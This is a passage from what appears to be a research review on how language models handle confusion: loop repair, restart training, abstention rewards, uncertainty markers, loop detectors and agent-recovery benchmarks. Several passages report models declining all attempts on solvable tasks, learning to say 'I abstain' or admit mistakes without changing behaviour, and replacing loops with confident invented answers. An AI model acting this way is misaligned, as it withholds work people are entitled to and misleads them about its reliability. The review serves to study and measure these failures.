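| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.9 | 78.7 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
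| Phi-4, 14B | 61.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

Qwen2.5 originally lost 26.1 points when the instructions came in pieces, and training recovered 19.8 of those points (76%). Across the five models, training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Training also lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when it received all the pieces at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model this small has little spare capacity for new behaviour.

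Llama 3.1 improved much more when it practised on its own replies. It scored 55.6 after the first stage alone. Adding the second stage raised this to 60.0 when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7 when the model wrote them itself. Learning from a stronger model did not bring the same benefit. When Llama 3.2 learned from the larger Llama 3.1 in the usual way, its score in conversations fell from 39.2 to 30.7. Prompts and automatic checks meant to make a model wait for all the information helped little and sometimes made its performance worse.

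The trained models mostly avoid the first mistake instead of recovering from it. They write a short request instead of a long guess, which shortened conversations by up to a third in four of the models and left fewer errors in the context. In a small additional test that came closer to testing recovery, the simulated user gave some false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 remained about as accurate as with a user who made no mistakes. The main test used only about 100 problems, with ten runs each, and users who never changed their goals.

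### Training a model to start again

A model that has taken a wrong path may do better to start over. In *Re2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off incorrect solutions at several points and had models continue them. For most of these solutions, continuing from just the first 20% of the text was substantially less likely to succeed than starting from scratch.

They then used reinforcement learning to teach models to restart. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and the program cuts each one at a random point in its first 80%. The model continues each fragment eight times and can either give an answer or choose to restart. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns the estimated chance of success from a fresh start:

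C × (1 − S^R)/(1 − S)

Here *C* is the share of continuations from the other fragments that end in a correct answer, *S* is the share that end in another restart, and *R* is the maximum number of rounds, set at five. The formula adds up the chance of succeeding in the first round, the second round and so on. If *C* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.3, the formula gives a restart a reward of about 0.57. Training therefore favours restarting when the current attempt has less than about a 57% chance of success.

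Before training, models chose to restart only 0.5% of the time. Training raised this to over 30%. The table compares the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning that used a similar amount of generated text:

| Model | Ordinary training, average of five tests | Training with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, base model | 47.4% | 52.9% |
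| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 55.9% | 60.5% |

This comparison favours restarting, because the software kept sampling until the model gave an answer, which could take several attempts. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts and chose the final answer by vote, restarting was consistently better only with more than 64 attempts. With few attempts, it could be worse, because many attempts ended without an answer.

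A restart removes the failed attempt from the context, which should reduce both self-reinforcement and self-conditioning. It also discards any correct work. On problems that the original model never solved, the trained model almost always restarted. A model with no option to give up could therefore restart until it ran out of tokens.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, tried to improve recovery within a single chain of thought. Reasoning models often write an answer, express doubt about it and then write another. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the whole chain based on its last answer. Lee and colleagues divided the chain at each answer, rewarding sections that led to a correct answer and penalising those that led to a wrong one. If a chain reaches the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one, the first section is rewarded and the second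 is penalised.

The best version of the method averaged 59.5% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 57.0% for a standard method. A better underlying training algorithm reached 58.1% by itself, so dividing the chain accounted for only slightly more than half of the improvement. The evidence about behaviour is more encouraging. In correct chains, the model resolved about twice as many contradictions as it did with the standard method (0.92 per chain against 0.47).

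### Training a model to decline

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave models the option of a safe response, such as "I don't know". A success scores 1, the safe response scores *c* and an error scores 0, with *c* between 0 and 1. The model should therefore try only when its chance of success is above *c*, so *c* serves as a confidence threshold, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring system.

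Ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards often failed. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Declining gives it twice the average reward of trying, so it soon declines almost every time. It then makes too few attempts to learn how to succeed, and further training can't reverse this. In a simple maze task, models trained with standard methods declined every time after a few training steps, although every maze had a solution.

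The proposed method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so a model that always declines gets a very poor score. In the example with a 20% success rate, the model would maximize the original rewards by never trying, but it maximizes the new formula by trying three times in four. GracefulRL therefore keeps the model learning, but can also make it try more often than the original rewards would justify.

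Arora and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME problems, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model always answered under the least cautious instruction, about 21% of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds under the most cautious one. That is still below the 80% threshold that this instruction represented in training.

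The model often explained why it was stopping, for example that it couldn't remember a technique or had found an error in its derivation. A similar model that had learned only to succeed wrote "I'll guess" instead. The caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a combined measure of appropriate abstention rose from 0.47 with a mild instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard Qwen3 assistant of the same size scored 0.59.

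Caution doesn't always reduce success. In Minesweeper, where a player reveals squares and loses on hitting a mine, the model could fall back on avoiding mines without finishing the game. With *c* at 0.5, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win from. They haven't tested coding agents or long tasks, where a safe response is harder to define.

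### Training a model to flag its doubts

A model can also give an answer and warn the reader about it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. They set the following rewards:

| Outcome | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 | 3.5 |
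| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of a correct answer is *p*, the marker is worthwhile when 3.5*p* exceeds 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 57%. On one set of test questions, confident factual errors with no marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still came with no warning.

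Average accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because more responses included a properly marked final answer rather than because the answers themselves improved. The share of responses with a marked answer rose from 59% before training to almost 100% after. If responses without one counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence after answering. With a stated confidence *q*, a correct answer earned 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*². If the true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when the model states its true chance of being correct (*q* = *p*). The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, and accuracy changed little. Stated confidence was a poor guide in the models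 that Mason and Anand tested, which had no such training, but this result suggests that training can make it much more useful.

### Symptoms, first mistakes and responses

These methods act at different points in a failure:

| Method | What it repairs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, nucleus sampling, penalties | The symptom | The missing knowledge or step |
| Unlikelihood training and the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues | The symptom | The missing knowledge or step |
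| Antidoom | The first wrong step of a loop | Wrong alternatives and new loops |
| *Found in Conversation* | The first wrong step, an answer given too early | Mistakes with other causes |
| Restarting | The response to being lost | Problems the model can't solve |
| GracefulRL | The response to being lost | Some wrong answers, and useful partial work left out |
| Uncertainty marker and stated confidence | The response to being lost | The wrong answer itself |

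Two repairs from earlier sections also fit this division. Keeping false attention sinks from forming prevents an early step towards divergence, while activation capping corrects persona drift after it begins.

Preventing the first mistake is usually best when developers can identify it. But no developer can anticipate every gap in a model's knowledge, so a model also needs a good way to respond when prevention fails. Changing the sampling settings is still reasonable when someone has to stop loops quickly in a model they can't retrain.

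### Do fewer loops mean more hidden errors?

A method that turns loops into invented answers could leave users worse off, because invented answers are harder to notice. The best direct evidence that methods can turn loops into inventions is the sampling experiment by Ivgi and colleagues, but they used models from 2024 or earlier and changed only how the software selected tokens.

Benchmark scores can't settle the question for Antidoom and the Lempel-Ziv penalty. A typical test gives no points for a loop or a wrong answer, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the score. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and loops on 10. After a repair, three of the ten loops become correct answers and seven become wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 53%, but the user gets 47 wrong answers instead of 40. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the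 score would fall from 10 to 6. On a multiple-choice test, even replacing the loops with random guesses would raise accuracy.

The higher scores after Antidoom show that some of the former loops now end in correct answers, but not how many end in confident mistakes. Other researchers had removed repetition in Qwen3.5-4B, one of the two models Liquid AI repaired, by editing neurons, and about half the affected responses still ran to the token limit. Some failures can therefore stay visible in a different form.

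The experiments by Arora and Guo show that training can also make hidden failures visible, by turning wrong guesses into admissions or warnings. The reward in GracefulRL suggests how to remove loops without encouraging made-up answers. An admission gets a reward of *c*, while a made-up answer gets no reward. If a response that loops until the token limit also counts as an error and gets no reward, the model gains nothing by replacing a loop with a made-up answer.

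## How can behaviour under confusion be tested and detected?

On most benchmarks, a loop, an invented answer and an honest "I don't know" all score zero, so the total score can't show how a model behaves when it is confused. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four widely used benchmarks and found that none of them gives credit for abstaining.

### Counting each outcome separately

A test can avoid this by recording what kind of failure occurred. *Know2Guess* (2026) sorts replies into attempted answers, admissions of ignorance, refusals on policy grounds and replies that the grading program can't read. A loop would probably fall into the last group. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen count every reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination, so a loop would count as one too.

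A test also has to penalise needless abstention. AbstentionBench does this by measuring both recall and precision, as *TIAR* (2026) describes. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were justified. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 60, 45 of them correctly. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall but only 50% precision.

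These numbers depend on how the grader recognises an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared two ways of grading the same replies from a reasoning model. A language model judge counted 20% of them as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

### Repeated text

The simplest loop detector counts repeated spans. It needs only the text, so anyone can use it on any model, but it can't detect a loop until the model has repeated itself several times.

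Small variations can hide a loop from a detector. The main detector in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* looks for an exact cycle of tokens, so it missed an output in which every line contained the same phrase but began with a new line number and ended in either "Minor" or "Major". A second check, for repeated phrases, caught the loop. But looser rules can also flag text that isn't looping, and Pipis and colleagues found that theirs mostly flagged legitimate mathematics.

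Entropy is another possible signal, but it drops only when exact repetition begins, so it gives little extra warning. Many tokens in ordinary reasoning also have almost no entropy, so a detector would have to wait for a long run of them, and familiar text such as standard code could still set it off.

### The "meltdown" measure for agents

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured the entropy of an agent's tool calls, such as reading a file or searching the web, instead of the entropy of its words. For each window of five consecutive calls, they worked out the share that went to each tool and calculated the entropy of those shares. They defined the start of a meltdown as the point when the entropy first exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five calls earlier.

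Ten open models attempted 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The table shows how often each model had a meltdown, by the time a person would need for the task, and how often it completed the longest tasks:

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Longest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% | 83% |
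| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Five others | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 8–56% |

On the longest tasks, half of DeepSeek V3's meltdowns had begun by about step 17, and half of MiniMax M2.5's by about step 24.

The two models with the most meltdowns were also among the most successful. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead to meltdowns.

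There may be a simpler explanation. The measure detects a rise in the variety of tools used, which may or may not mean that the agent is confused. Five calls divided among three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, while five calls that include four different tools have at least 1.92. The threshold of 1.711 lies between them, so the alarm goes off whenever an agent uses at least four tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. A competent programmer might do the same by listing a folder, reading a file, rewriting it and running the tests. An agent that keeps repeating one call has an entropy of zero and can never trigger the alarm, though a separate rule ended runs in which the same call appeared three times within six steps.

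### A warning before the text repeats

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also monitor its internal states. The early-warning method in *Circular Reasoning* does this to catch statement loops at the stage of semantic repetition. A simple classifier gives each new sentence a score:

x = w · h + b

Here *h* is the average internal state over the sentence, and *w* and *b* are numbers the classifier learned. A higher score means that the state looks more like a loop. A single score is unreliable, so the method adds up small shifts with a technique called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

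new total = max(0, old total + x − r)

The reference value *r* is the average score in normal responses. Sentences with above-average scores raise the total, those with below-average scores lower it, and it never falls below zero. The alarm goes off only if the total stays above a limit for several sentences in a row. Suppose *r* is −2, the limit is 6 and the total has to exceed it for three sentences:

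| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

The score for sentence 2 cancels the slightly high score for sentence 1. From sentence 3 on, every score is a little above average. The total passes the limit at sentence 6, and the alarm goes off at sentence 8.

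The researchers tested eight open reasoning models on LoopBench, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses from each. Depending on the model, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat. These warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences early, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The method also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Raising an alarm at the first sentence above the limit would have caught more loops (72% to 86%), but it would also have raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal responses.

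The false alarm rate is surprisingly high. The researchers set the limit at or above the highest total in a separate set of normal responses. If that set contained 50 responses and new ones resembled them, only about 2% of the new ones should exceed the limit. The limit evidently generalized poorly, even to other responses on the same benchmark, and it might do worse on ordinary requests.

### Why most alarms can be false

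Half of the responses in such a test may be loops, but loops are rare in real use, so most of a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses loop, and a detector catches 95% of loops with a false alarm rate of 2%. It flags 95 of the 100 loops and 198 of the 9,900 normal responses, so only about a third of its 293 alarms are correct.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common loops are. The last column uses rates close to those of the CUSUM method:

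| Responses that loop | Correct alarms (95% caught, 2% false alarms) | Correct alarms (74% caught, 24% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 76% |
| 10% | 84% | 26% |
| 1% | 32% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The share of outputs that loop can also change suddenly, because attackers can provoke loops to waste computing power. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes such attacks.

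A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if each false alarm does little harm. In the 1% example, stopping every flagged response would cut off 198 good answers to end 95 loops. A service could instead run a second check on the 293 flagged responses. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 loops and four good answers would remain flagged. Two detectors that rely on similar signals would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

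### How well agents recover from their own errors

Detecting trouble doesn't show whether a model can deal with it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with errors that agents had made on their own. Ten open models attempted tasks in customer service, personal apps and other software. The researchers saved 129 moments just after an error had changed something, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software had reported success, so nothing signalled a mistake. Twelve models then continued from these moments under four conditions, each adding to the one before: no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and a repair plan.

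For a complete recovery, the agent had to undo the error, leave other data intact and finish the task. When a customer was involved, it also had to follow company policy, tell the customer about the error and make no false claims.

| Help given | Error corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Error corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
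| Notice | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best of the twelve models. Telling most of the others that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. The recovery rates include 15 errors that no permitted action could fix and 57 for which the researchers didn't know of a fix. On errors with a known fix in the two environments where GPT-6.1-sol ran, it completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. SecondChance didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

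The separate scores show failures that a task score would not. In the tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test left the error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place. In customer service, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%. In one set of tasks, 13 of 84 runs that had fixed the error with the help of a plan later undid the fix.

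*When to Intervene?* by Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) reports more hopeful results, based on 1,403 errors found in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Without help, the agents recovered from 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Half of these recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and was back at the airline's site three steps later.

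The two studies probably reached different results because they involved different kinds of error. A misplaced click is usually visible on the next screen. Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had caused lasting damage despite a success message, and most of their models continued from another model's work. An agent that corrects visible mistakes well may therefore still be poor at finding hidden ones.

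Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. Both recovery and success may be more likely on easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that recovery caused the success. But it suggests that recovering from some errors helps little if another error still blocks the task.

Since agents fix many of their own errors, an outside monitor should ideally step in only when the agent won't recover. The researchers trained a system to predict whether the agent would recover, using the last few steps before an error. It was right 74% to 77% of the time, but missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors the agents never fixed. They didn't test whether stepping in would have helped.

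### A proposed test of recovery

A fuller test could apply the same measures to chat replies, chains of thought and agents. The design proposed below combines parts of existing studies.

The test would create trouble for a model in three ways. Some requests would have no complete answer, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. In other cases, the tester would plant an error in the model's earlier work, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. In the remaining cases, the model would continue a failed run from just after the trouble began.

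Each case would have a matching version without the problem. For the rings, this could be a request for 25 countries in Africa, which has more than enough. For a planted error, it would be the same text with the correct value. These versions would show how often the model stops unnecessarily, and whether it can do the task at all when nothing is wrong.

| Question | What the tester would record |
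|---|---|
| Does the model notice? | Whether it names the problem or acts to correct it |
| How soon? | The share of cases noticed within a fixed number of steps or tokens |
| What does it say? | Whether the reply identifies the real problem and makes no false claims |
| Does it recover? | Whether it fixes the problem or, if no fix exists, keeps the sound work and stops |
| Does it stop without need? | How often it stops, restarts or asks for help on the sound twins |

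The average delay before a model notices a problem would be misleading because it leaves out every problem the model never noticed. A model that noticed only the most obvious problems could have the shortest average delay. The share of problems noticed within a set number of steps, such as five, also accounts for the ones the model missed.

Recovery also needs a strict definition. *Sentry* (2026), a system that repairs agents' failures, counts a failure as resolved only if the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and resumed valid progress based on what it observes. An apology alone wouldn't qualify. The tester should check again at the end of the run, since models sometimes undo their own corrections.

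The scores for detecting problems and for stopping on sound tasks should stay separate because their relative importance depends on how often problems occur. Suppose model A detects 90% of problems but also stops on 40% of sound tasks, while model B detects 70% and stops on 5%. If 100 of 1,000 real tasks go wrong, A detects 20 more problems than B but interrupts 360 sound tasks instead of 45. An average of the two scores could hide that difference.

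### Planted trouble may differ from natural trouble

Many benchmarks use planted errors because they are easy to create and repeat. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several such benchmarks, including one that disrupts the connection to the model and lowers success rates by up to 50 percentage points. Unlike a broken connection, an agent's own mistakes often produce no obvious sign that something has gone wrong.

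Planted errors can be unnatural even when they come without an error message. *When Tools Fail* (2026) instructed a language model to corrupt the results that tools return, without an error message but in a way that would be obvious to a reader. Four models still completed only 22% to 27% of the tasks on average, and 23% to 29% with a hint. Subtler errors might be even harder for models to handle.

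The rules of a test can also determine whether recovery is possible. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated faults in the hardware that runs a model. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, but never from "token storms", which are outputs with no valid action. The benchmark ended a run as soon as the agent produced such an output, so no agent could recover.

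A tester could check whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones by running the same models on both. If the models rank in a similar order on each, planted errors are probably good enough for comparing models, and they are easier to produce. Having a model continue from the opening of a failed run is closer to a natural error, but only if that model wrote the opening.

### A model may learn the phrases without the behaviour

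A model trained for such a test could learn to write "I may have made a mistake" without getting any better at finding mistakes. In SecondChance, for example, when gpt-oss-20b was given a repair plan in customer service, it acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs but corrected it in none.

Moon found the same gap in abstention when he tested twelve versions of small open models with the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Adding one line that told the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models had responded to the wording and not to the threshold. In Kalai and colleagues' own test, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all of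 them scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Training didn't reliably fix this. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. A similarly trained Qwen model did better at the unseen threshold.

Testers can make such shortcuts harder by varying the wording of requests, using thresholds the model hasn't practised on, and scoring what the model does as well as what it says. Keeping some questions private helps to detect memorized answers. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in its factual test, and the scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence against memorized answers in that test, but a habit of saying "I don't know" would carry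 over to private questions as easily as a model's real knowledge of its limits. Varied wording and sound twins are better checks for that habit.
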